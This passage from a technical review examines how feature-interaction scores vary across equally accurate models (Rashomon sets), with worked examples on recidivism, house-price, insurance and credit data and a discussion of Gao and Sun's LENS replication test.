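| prior crimes, juvenile crime | −6.80 to 2.59 | −0.19 to 0.22 | −0.021 to 0.019 |
| gender, current charge | −13.62 to 3.71 | −0.35 to 0.21 | −0.020 to 0.016 |

Across all 15 pairs, the greedy ranges are 8 to 34 times as wide as those from weight perturbation and 77 to 479 times as wide as those from new seeds. Li and colleagues count this as an advantage of the greedy search. Wider ranges are better for finding the limits of the Rashomon set, provided every sampled model belongs to it, because a sample can only make a range too narrow. But the seeds, which barely changed the scores, are a better guide to whether next month's retrained model will use the same interactions.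 The greedy search deliberately distorts copies of one network until they reach the tolerance, and ordinary training might never produce such models.

All 45 ranges include zero. Correlation can offset an interaction in FIS, so a pair can score zero and still interact. The ranges therefore do not establish that no pair has to interact in an accurate model, as they would if FIS measured interaction alone.

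Li and colleagues also compared their greedy search with *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019), which approximates the Rashomon set of a logistic regression by an ellipsoid and reports the importance of single features. Using the same logistic model and tolerance, they found wider ranges for five of the six features, which they describe as promising. For four features, however, the two methods' ranges do not overlap. The importance of prior crimes runs from 1.12 to 1.37 in the greedy search and from 0.99 to 1.12 in the ellipsoid, whose upper end is slightly below 1.12 of the greedy search before rounding. Both samples should include models close to the reference, so their ranges should overlap even if their widths differ. The two methods therefore probably measured importance differently.

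They then improved the logistic model and computed its FIS ranges too. The score for prior crimes with juvenile crime can vary about as much as the score for prior crimes with the current charge. Any interaction in a logistic regression without product terms comes from the conversion to probabilities, and FIS adds the effects of correlation and the loss.

New seeds can matter more than they did here. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. Varying the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ.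 On tabular data, these networks also tended to agree least on which features mattered most. Apicella and colleagues compared scores for single features, so their results do not show whether interactions vary in the same way.

### Interactions that masks cannot create

Rescaling the inputs of an additive model leaves it additive, because each main effect still depends on one feature. More generally, if a pair of features does not interact in the reference model by Friedman and Popescu's definition, it does not interact in any masked version. The full Rashomon set, which contains all functions within the tolerance, can include models where the pair does interact. For example, if $f^*=x_1+x_2$ with independent features of variance 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, the set includes $x_1+x_2+0.32x_1x_2$, which no mask of $f^*$ can produce.

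Masks also restrict the models when the reference does contain an interaction. Applied to $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, they give

$$m_1x_1+m_2x_2+m_1m_2x_1x_2,$$

so the interaction changes only together with the main effects. With a tolerance of 0.1, the coefficient of the product can range from 0.68 to 1.32 in the full set but only from about 0.75 to 1.26 with masks. Removing the interaction entirely would require setting one mask to zero, which also removes a main effect.

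Li and colleagues argue formally that masked versions of a reference model can represent every model in the Rashomon set. They conclude that for any good model, some masked version of the reference has about the same loss. Even if that is true, models with the same loss can contain different interactions, which is the reason for studying a Rashomon set.

This gap weakens another of their conclusions. They trained a network on data from the fourth function that Tsang and colleagues wrote to test ArchDetect, and the interactions detected in the network matched the true ones with an AUC of only 0.56. They then explored masked versions of the network and found that the range of each pair's score exceeded the detection threshold. They conclude from this that the Rashomon set always contains a model in which certain features interact.

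The AUC of 0.56 is also NID's result on this function, so it may partly reflect the detector's errors and does not necessarily mean that the network did badly. Nearly all the interacting pairs come only from the 20-feature AND term, whose conditions almost never hold in random data. The term's variance is about 0.000004, so a network could ignore it and lose almost no accuracy.

The conclusion about the Rashomon set is trivially true, because if the model class includes $f^*$, so does the set, and $f^*$ contains all the real interactions. A flexible class also contains models with spurious interactions of strength up to $\sqrt\epsilon$ between any independent features. The existence of a model in which a pair interacts is therefore no evidence that the pair interacts in the data. For example, one of the four pairs in Li and colleagues' plots does not interact in the function.

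By contrast, the claim is false in a class of additive models. It also does not follow from the mask experiment, because masks cannot add an interaction that the reference model lacks. The scores may cross the threshold because of the other factors that can make FIS nonzero.

### An image and a set of battery materials

Li and colleagues also applied FIS to a vision transformer, a type of image classifier, using a photograph of a dog and a cat. The model's top guesses were two dog breeds, Pekinese (0.49) and Japanese spaniel (0.16), followed by tiger cat (0.06). They treated each segment of the photograph as a feature. The dog's forehead was the most important segment on its own, but it was not in any of the five strongest interactions for the dog prediction. For the cat prediction, the strongest interactions involved segments of both animals. The most important features can therefore differ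 from those in the strongest interactions. But the example covers only one pretrained model and one image, so it is not evidence of how interactions vary among accurate models.

In another application, Li and colleagues trained separate networks to predict voltage, induced charge and capacity from data on 360 MXene compounds, layered materials that could be used in batteries. For induced charge, the FIS range was wide when a pair included the type of ion inserted between the layers. They point out that this fits the chemistry, because the ions cause the charge. However, they coded lithium, sodium, potassium and magnesium as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the network received these codes directly, a mask of 1.1 would change magnesium's code from 3 to 3.3, which matches no ion, but leave lithium's at 0, so part of the range would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

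### Other ways to build the set

A follow-up paper, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024), proposes two requirements for sampling methods. A method should work with any kind of model and any order of interaction, and it should avoid wasting effort on models outside the tolerance or models with identical explanations. The paper represents each good model as the reference model applied to transformed inputs. This could overcome the limit on masks if the transformation is allowed to mix features. For example, replacing $x_2$ with $x_2+x_1x_2$ turns $x_1+x_2$ into $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, which multiplying each column by a constant cannot do.

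Sampling is unnecessary for small decision trees. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every tree within the tolerance. The algorithm in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop at any point.

Both methods need time and memory that grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that 20 yes-or-no features already allow about $8.4\times10^{18}$ trees of depth 4. Their algorithm, PRAXIS, considers each possible split, uses a fast method to complete the tree on both sides, and discards the split if the resulting tree exceeds the tolerance. It runs orders of magnitude faster than the exact methods and usually recovers almost the whole set.

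Heile and colleagues note that once the set is available, a simple loop over it can find the tree that is best by any other criterion. The same loop could compute the exact range of an interaction score, but work on these sets has concentrated on single features and choosing a model.

Such a range would also need careful interpretation, because these trees output only 0 or 1. An additive function of two yes-or-no features that both matter takes at least three different values, so any tree whose predictions depend on more than one feature must contain an interaction, even if the probability of the outcome is additive.

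The additive models in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) have the opposite restriction. Each curve in these models depends on one feature, so no model in the set has interactions on the scale where the curves add up. The paper approximates the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid in the space of the model's weights. It uses the ellipsoid to compute each feature's lowest and highest importance, and to search for models that meet a condition, such as a prediction that never falls as a feature rises.

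With squared loss the ellipsoid is exact. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, give a formula for the range of any quantity that is linear in the weights. They apply it to additive models, but it remains valid if an analyst adds a product term. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ can then vary by

$$\pm\sqrt{\delta/v},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed increase in mean squared error and $v$ is the variance of $x_1x_2$ that the model's other terms cannot explain. Suppose the other terms include $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and both features are standard normal. If they are independent, $v$ is 1, and with $\delta=0.01$ the coefficient can vary by 0.1 in either direction. At a correlation of 0.9, $v$ is only 0.02, and the coefficient can vary by 0.71.

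*Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) uses a class of models that can represent interactions directly. Each model sorts the combinations of feature values into groups and predicts the same average outcome for every combination in a group. A model that puts every combination in its own group can represent any interaction.

Several recent methods combine different types of model. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) builds sets from AutoML packages, which automatically train and compare many models, and shows the three most important features in each one. *CASHomon Sets* considers 8,000 settings for each learning algorithm, including boosted trees, neural networks and elastic nets. Testing them all would be slow, so the method predicts their performance and tests those that would best help determine which belong in the set. A setting belongs if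 its error is at most 5% above that of the best model of any type.

This definition can exclude an entire single-class Rashomon set. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, none of the small trees of the type TreeFARMS enumerates performed well enough to enter the combined set. Models that are equally accurate within one class may therefore be clearly worse than the best model available. On the recidivism data, the combined set contained 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 ordinary decision trees, among others. Such a set would be well suited to comparing interactions because it can include both linear and flexible models, but *CASHomon Sets* reports only the importance of single features.

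| Source | Models compared | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | mainly one network with rescaled inputs | interactions and single features |
| Li, Barnard and Deng | a reference model with transformed inputs | defined for single features and interactions |
| *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* | all good small trees | single features |
| Zhong and colleagues | additive models | single features |
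| Laberge and colleagues | additive models, kernel regressions, random forests | single features |
| *CASHomon Sets* | models of several types | single features |
| Apicella and colleagues | retrained networks | single features |

### Ranges and consensus orderings

The ranges that Li and colleagues report show whether a feature pair could be unimportant in some good model, but they don't always show whether the models agree on which of two pairs is more important. Two pairs' ranges may overlap even though the first pair scores higher than the second in every model.

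Laberge and colleagues deal with this by reporting only statements that hold for all good models. They rank one feature above another only if it ranks higher in every good model, and otherwise leave the two unranked, which gives a partial order.

They illustrate the method with five neural networks trained on data from

$$-8\cos(x_1-x_2)\cos(x_1+x_2)+1.5x_3$$

plus a little noise. The networks had test errors between 0.47 and 0.62, against a standard deviation of 4.91 in the outcome. For a case with $x_1=x_2$, four networks gave $x_2$ more credit than $x_1$, and one did the reverse. The function treats the two features identically, so neither order is right. Averaging the networks or their rankings still puts $x_2$ first. The consensus method leaves $x_1$ and $x_2$ unranked and reports only that both matter more than $x_3$, on which all five networks agree.

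The function is also additive, although its formula appears to contain an interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$. By a trigonometric identity, it equals $-4\cos 2x_1-4\cos 2x_2+1.5x_3$. Any interaction the networks learned between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is therefore spurious, and Laberge and colleagues' single-feature scores would not reveal it.

In another example, they fitted kernel ridge regression, a smooth nonlinear model, to risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. They compared a 22-year-old Black defendant whom COMPAS had rated 6 out of 10 with a 54-year-old white defendant whom it had rated 3. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the difference. Among models with a loss up to 2% higher, race's contribution was negative in some, so the method does not assign it a direction. In all of them, age contributed positively and was the most important feature.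 These contributions include shares of any interactions, so race's contribution may vary partly because the models combine race with other features differently.

The same approach could rank interactions. With independent features, the loss formulas guarantee the order of two pairs only when their strengths differ by at least $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Suppose three interactions explain 25%, 9% and 4% of the variance of an outcome with variance 1, so their strengths are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.01$, the required difference is about 0.14. The first interaction is therefore stronger than the other two in every good model, but the order of the second and third is not guaranteed.

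Laberge and colleagues' method for random forests would need little change to cover interactions, at least for Shapley interaction indices. They train 1,000 trees and treat every average of at least $m$ of them as a possible forest, choosing $m$ so that all these forests stay within the tolerance. The lowest score a feature can have is then the average of its $m$ lowest scores in individual trees. This works for any score that is linear in the model, including a pair's Shapley interaction in a single case, but not for the interaction energy, which squares the interaction, or for the H-statistic.

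A larger tolerance leaves fewer statements on which all models agree. Laberge and colleagues plot this decline and choose a tolerance where a small increase would change little. In their house-price example, they allow about 200 dollars of extra error. An incomplete sample can make the consensus look stronger and the ranges narrower than they are, because it can miss models that disagree. The random forest method has this weakness because it considers only some of the forests within the tolerance. The choice of model class can also produce agreement by itself. No model in Zhong and colleagues' set contains interactions between features, because the class excludes them.

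## Interactions reported on the same real data

Nobody knows which features truly interact in house prices or insurance claims, so on real data researchers can only compare analyses with one another. These analyses often use different models as well as different scores, and either difference can cause a disagreement.

### One model of California house values

Fumagalli and colleagues trained one XGBoost model on California house values and computed pure and full scores for it, using the sensitivity game with marginal filling-in. In the pure scores, latitude and longitude are important on their own, and median income has almost no effect. In the full scores, income has a strong effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. An analyst with only the pure scores might conclude that the model barely uses income.

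The pure score for latitude with longitude is negative. This can't happen with independent features, because the score is then the variance of the pair's own term. With correlated features it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f_{12})+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_1,f_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_1+f_2,\,f_{12}),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the main effects and $f_{12}$ is the pair's term. Places further north in California tend to lie further west. If predicted values fall towards the north and towards the east, the two main effects partly offset each other and their covariance is negative. The score can then be negative even in an additive model. Fumagalli and colleagues interpret the negative score as redundancy between the two features, which is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether they interact.

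Correlation affects the full scores too. Even in an additive model, a single feature's full score includes twice the covariance of its main effect with every other main effect, so income's high score alone does not prove that it interacts with anything. The scores for pairs are better evidence, because in an additive model a pair's pure and full scores both equal twice the covariance of its two main effects. A gap between them therefore means the model is not additive.

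Marginal filling-in also works poorly for map coordinates because it can combine one place's latitude with another's longitude. San Diego's latitude with San Francisco's longitude is a point in the Pacific Ocean, and Sacramento's latitude with Los Angeles's longitude is in Nevada. Part of each score therefore comes from predictions for places where the dataset has no houses.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar contrast in a language model that rates sentiment from $-1$ to $1$. The model rated the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" 0.81, against a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" has a negative pure effect, but its Shapley value and full effect are positive because it has strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

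### Two lists of insurance interactions

Several groups have searched for interactions in the same French motor insurance data, which cover 678,013 policies. The nine features, which form 36 pairs, describe the car (power, age, brand and fuel), the driver (age and bonus-malus level, a score that rises after claims) and the place (area type, population density and region).

Actuaries usually predict claims with a generalized linear model (GLM), which in this case adds up effects on the logarithm of the claim rate. Schelldorfer and Wüthrich (2019) looked for interactions missing from such a GLM and reported five. Havrylenko and Heger (2022), in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*, started from the same GLM and also trained a boosted-tree model, in which five pairs had an H-statistic clearly above zero. The two lists share only two pairs:

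| Pair | Schelldorfer and Wüthrich | H-statistic in the boosted model | NID rank in a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle age, fuel | reported | 0.34 | 2 |
| driver age, bonus-malus | reported | 0.17 | 9 |
| vehicle age, brand | reported | 0 | 7 |
| power, vehicle age | reported | 0 | 22 |
| power, brand | reported | 0 | 26 |
| driver age, region | – | 0.27 | 15 |
| bonus-malus, brand | – | 0.10 | 6 |
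| vehicle age, bonus-malus | – | 0.07 | 1 |

The last column comes from a network that Havrylenko and Heger trained on the same data.

The two lists come from different kinds of search. Wüthrich and Merz, in *Yes, we CANN!*, propose adding a neural network to a GLM whose fitted weights can stay fixed. Wüthrich (2019), in *Yes, we CANN!*, a talk with the same title, shows how to use this to find a missing interaction. The added network $n$ receives only two features, and the predicted claim rate is

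$$\exp\{\mathrm{GLM}(\mathbf{x})+n(x_j,x_k)\}.$$

If the loss on new data falls, the pair becomes a candidate for the GLM. But the network can also lower the loss by correcting main effects. For example, if the GLM has the wrong curve for vehicle age, a network that receives vehicle age and brand can improve the predictions even if the two don't interact.

Havrylenko and Heger instead trained models on all nine features and then scored the pairs. Their network and boosted trees both build on the GLM's predictions, but the trees are more accurate. The Poisson deviance, a loss for counts, is 0.375 for the GLM, 0.364 with the network and 0.343 with the trees. Because Havrylenko and Heger applied the H-statistic and NID to different models with different accuracy, the table cannot show how much of the two detectors' disagreement comes from the detectors themselves.

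The zero for vehicle age with brand is more informative. In XGBoost models that Gao and Sun trained on the same data, this pair has the highest interaction energy in all five random splits. The energy is the numerator of the squared H-statistic, so switching between these scores can't turn the strongest interaction into zero, and the models themselves must differ. A boosted model can contain an interaction only between features that share a tree. Havrylenko and Heger's best model had just 100 trees, while Gao and Sun's standard set-up allows 1,000, each up to six splits deep.

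The nonzero H-values are also hard to compare with those from other studies. The trees only correct the GLM, so if the statistic describes the trees alone, its denominator leaves out the GLM's main effects. The statistic can also be unstable. In Havrylenko and Heger's test on artificial data, the two pairs that truly interact ranked highest with 10,000 rows, but with 100,000 rows some pairs that do not interact scored 1.

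Even with the ranking fixed, the choice of which interaction to add depended on the selection criterion. Havrylenko and Heger added each of NID's top ten pairs to the GLM in turn, and all ten versions had the same deviance on the test data, 0.3696. The Akaike criterion, which penalises extra coefficients, favoured bonus-malus with region. The Bayesian criterion, which penalises them more heavily, favoured vehicle age with fuel, which needs far fewer coefficients.

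### Gao and Sun's replication test

Gao and Sun's test, called LENS, keeps an interaction only if a second model learns it from separate data. It has five steps:

1. Divide the data at random into three parts. Train one model on the first part and another on the second, using the same algorithm and settings.
2. For each pair, compute the partial-dependence surface in both models on a grid and remove the main effects. This leaves two tables of the interaction, $r_D$ for the first model and $r_C$ for the second.
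3. Compute the replication ratio, the share of the first table that the second reproduces.
4. Multiply the ratio by the pair's strength in the first model (the square root of its energy), and require the result to exceed a minimum.
5. Use the third part of the data to test whether it does, with a correction for the number of pairs.

The replication ratio is

$$\theta=\frac{\langle r_D,r_C\rangle}{\langle r_D,r_D\rangle},$$

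where the brackets multiply two tables cell by cell and average the products. The ratio is 1 if the second model reproduces the pattern exactly, 0.5 if it has the same pattern at half the size, and negative if the pattern is reversed. A strong but unrelated pattern gives a ratio near 0.

Noise in the first model lowers the ratio. If both models learn the same pattern with energy $S$, and each adds independent noise with energy $V$, the numerator averages $S$ and the denominator averages $S+V$. A ratio of 0.1 therefore suggests that about nine tenths of the first model's interaction energy is noise.

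The ratio doesn't depend on size, so two models that share a very faint pattern can have a ratio near 1. The reproduced strength must therefore exceed the largest of three values: a quarter of the pair's own strength, a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions (the strength floor). Without this floor, an average of 403 of the 1,225 pairs passed for neural networks on additive artificial data with 50 features, although none of the pairs interact.

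Testing many pairs at the 5% level would let some through by chance. Gao and Sun use the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sorts the p-values for $P$ pairs and keeps the $k$ smallest, for the largest $k$ at which the $k$th is at most

$$\frac{0.05\,k}{P\,(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1P)}.$$

With 36 pairs, a single pair would need a p-value below about 0.0003. The correction limits the expected share of false pairs in the list even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because they all use the same two models.

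### Which insurance interactions replicate

Gao and Sun repeated the test on five random splits of the insurance data. The table shows some of the pairs, with a strength rank of 1 for the strongest:

| Pair | Average strength rank | Average replication ratio | Range of the ratio | Splits that keep the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle age, brand | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.06 | 5 |
| driver age, bonus-malus | 2.2 | 0.62 | 0.43 to 0.89 | 5 |
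| vehicle age, region | 4.6 | 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0 |
| bonus-malus, region | 5.4 | 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.44 | 1 |
| bonus-malus, brand | 8.6 | 0.65 | 0.08 to 1.00 | 4 |
| vehicle age, fuel | 11.4 | 0.96 | 0.47 to 1.45 | 5 |
| brand, fuel | 20.0 | 0.99 | 0.59 to 1.59 | 5 |

Vehicle age and region are the fourth strongest pair on average, so a top-five list would usually include them, but the test never keeps this pair. It always keeps brand and fuel, even though that pair is much weaker.

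The interaction tables show why the two vehicle-age pairs differ. In the first split, new cars of a brand coded B12 have a predicted claim rate 2.3 times what the main effects alone give, and this one cell holds 64% of the pair's energy. The second model has a similar value in the same cell. The raw data show the same pattern, with 0.45 claims per policy-year for new B12 cars, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and between 0.10 and 0.19 for other brands' new cars. Replication can't show whether these claims are genuine, because an error in the insurer's records could appear in every part of the data.

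For vehicle age with region, most of the energy is again in the row for new cars, where the first model adjusts each region separately. The second model's adjustments are about the same size but mostly don't match the first model's. Each model had only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per region. Both models contain a strong interaction between vehicle age and region, so comparing only its strength would not have revealed the mismatch.

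Eleven pairs pass in at least four of the five splits. They include all five of Schelldorfer and Wüthrich's pairs and all five with a nonzero H-statistic, which together make eight different pairs. A random choice of 11 pairs would contain all eight about once in 183,000 tries. The other three (power with driver age, brand with fuel, and driver age with brand) appear in neither list.

Gao and Sun present this as agreement with the actuarial literature, but they compare their list with Havrylenko and Heger's H-statistic results, which were a check on the main method, NID. Only five of NID's top ten pairs are among the 11 stable ones, and about three would be expected by chance. The five missing pairs all combine vehicle age or bonus-malus with region, area type or fuel. All of these studies use the same policies, so their agreement is weak evidence that the interactions exist in another insurer's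 portfolio.

The kept pairs do improve predictions. Gao and Sun added them to an additive model and measured the deviance on new policies:

| Model | Pairs added | Deviance |
|---|---|---|
| additive | 0 | 0.3128 |
| with the seven strongest pairs | 7 | 0.3108 |
| with the pairs that pass the test | 12 on average | 0.3095 |
| with all pairs | 36 | 0.3091 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.3055 |

The kept pairs provide 90% of the improvement from adding all 36 pairs. Adding all of them closes only about half of the gap to XGBoost, so much of the remaining difference may come from higher-order terms or better main effects.

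The test was most useful with less data. With 20,000 policies per model, XGBoost predicted worse than the additive model (a deviance of 0.3173 against 0.3159). Adding only the pairs that passed the test, 6.6 on average, still lowered the additive model's deviance to 0.3132, while adding all 36 pairs lowered it only to 0.3143. A model that predicts poorly overall can thus contain useful interactions alongside a lot of noise.

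### Short, unstable lists on credit data

Gao and Sun also applied the test to two credit datasets, each with 23 features and 253 feature pairs. HELOC contains 10,459 credit applications, and UCI credit contains 30,000 cardholders. On both, XGBoost has little or no advantage over an additive model, so interactions can add little.

The test kept an average of 2.0 pairs on HELOC and 5.2 on UCI credit. The average Jaccard similarity between lists from different splits, which is the number of pairs two lists share divided by the number of distinct pairs across the two, was 0.05 on HELOC and 0.21 on UCI credit. Random lists of the same length would score about 0.005 and 0.01, so the selection isn't arbitrary, but the list from one split is a poor predictor of the list from another.

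Single features were more stable than pairs on UCI credit. The latest repayment status appeared in 16 of the 26 pairs selected across the five splits, usually with different features. Only its pair with the latest bill amount was selected in all five splits. Adding the selected pairs left the loss unchanged on HELOC and lowered it slightly on UCI credit, from 0.4312 to 0.4303.

The length of these lists depends heavily on the strength floor, which Gao and Sun chose using artificial data:

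| Strength floor | Pairs kept on HELOC | Pairs kept on UCI credit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.2 | 35.2 |
| 1% | 10.4 | 17.0 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| 3% | 0.2 | 3.6 |

Without a floor, the extra pairs made predictions on new data worse than those of the additive model. This is a good reason to have a floor, but it doesn't show that 2% is the right one.

### What the replication test leaves uncertain

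The p-values suggest much more precision than the replication supports. In the first insurance split, the ratio for vehicle age with brand was 0.78, with a standard error of about 0.001, but across the five splits it ranged from 0.78 to 1.06. The standard error covers only the choice of rows used to evaluate the two models, not how the ratio would change if both were retrained on new data. Gao and Sun say that their error guarantee applies only to the two trained models.

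The analyst's definition of a successful replication affects the list of insurance pairs much more than the significance level does, which hardly matters with so many evaluation rows. Changing the significance level from 1% to 20% left the average number of pairs at 12. Requiring a pair to reproduce half of its strength instead of a quarter cut the average to 6.4.

Splitting the data also limits each model to training on about a third of it. The number of insurance pairs kept grew from 6.6 with 20,000 policies per model to 12 with about 184,000, so an interaction that fails the test may be too weak to confirm with the data available.

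Both models also come from one learning algorithm, so they can make the same mistake. Gao and Sun give an example in which the true log claim rate is $ax_1+bx_2$, with each feature equal to $-1$ or $1$. A small tree first splits on $x_1$, then splits on $x_2$ only where $x_1=1$. It therefore ignores $x_2$ in half the cases, which creates an interaction of $(b/2)x_1x_2$. A second tree with the same structure reproduces this interaction exactly, and the strength floor does not exclude it if $b$ is large. The XGBoost models that shifted part of an interaction to correlated copies of the features also shared a pattern that replicates.

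Using the same settings can have a similar effect. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* reports 10,000 logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue, with 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights) on each of 100 data splits. The average accuracies of the strongly and weakly regularised models differ by only 0.21 percentage points. The gene HMGCS2 ranks among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits under strong regularisation and in none under weak regularisation. Two strongly regularised models would often agree on a gene that never ranks highly in weakly regularised models. These are scores for single genes, but a replication test for interactions that always uses one setting also can't show whether its results depend on that setting.

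LENS can also lose higher-order terms before the test begins, because it averages over the other features when it computes a pair's surface. In the California model, it could miss part of how income interacts with location.

Training two models on separate data shows what one training procedure tends to learn. A Rashomon set also includes accurate models that this procedure would never produce, so an interaction can replicate every time and still be absent from another accurate model. In the insurance data, the additive model's deviance is only 2.4% above XGBoost's. With the 5% tolerance used in *CASHomon Sets*, the additive model would count as equally good, although it contains none of the interactions that passed the test.

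Such a tolerance is loose for insurance claims, because most of the deviance is noise that no model can remove. In Wüthrich's results on the same data, predicting the same claim rate for everybody gives a loss only 7% higher than that of the GLM with an added network, and the GLM alone is within 2% of it. A tolerance set as a percentage of the total loss can therefore admit models that miss much of the predictable variation, including interactions.
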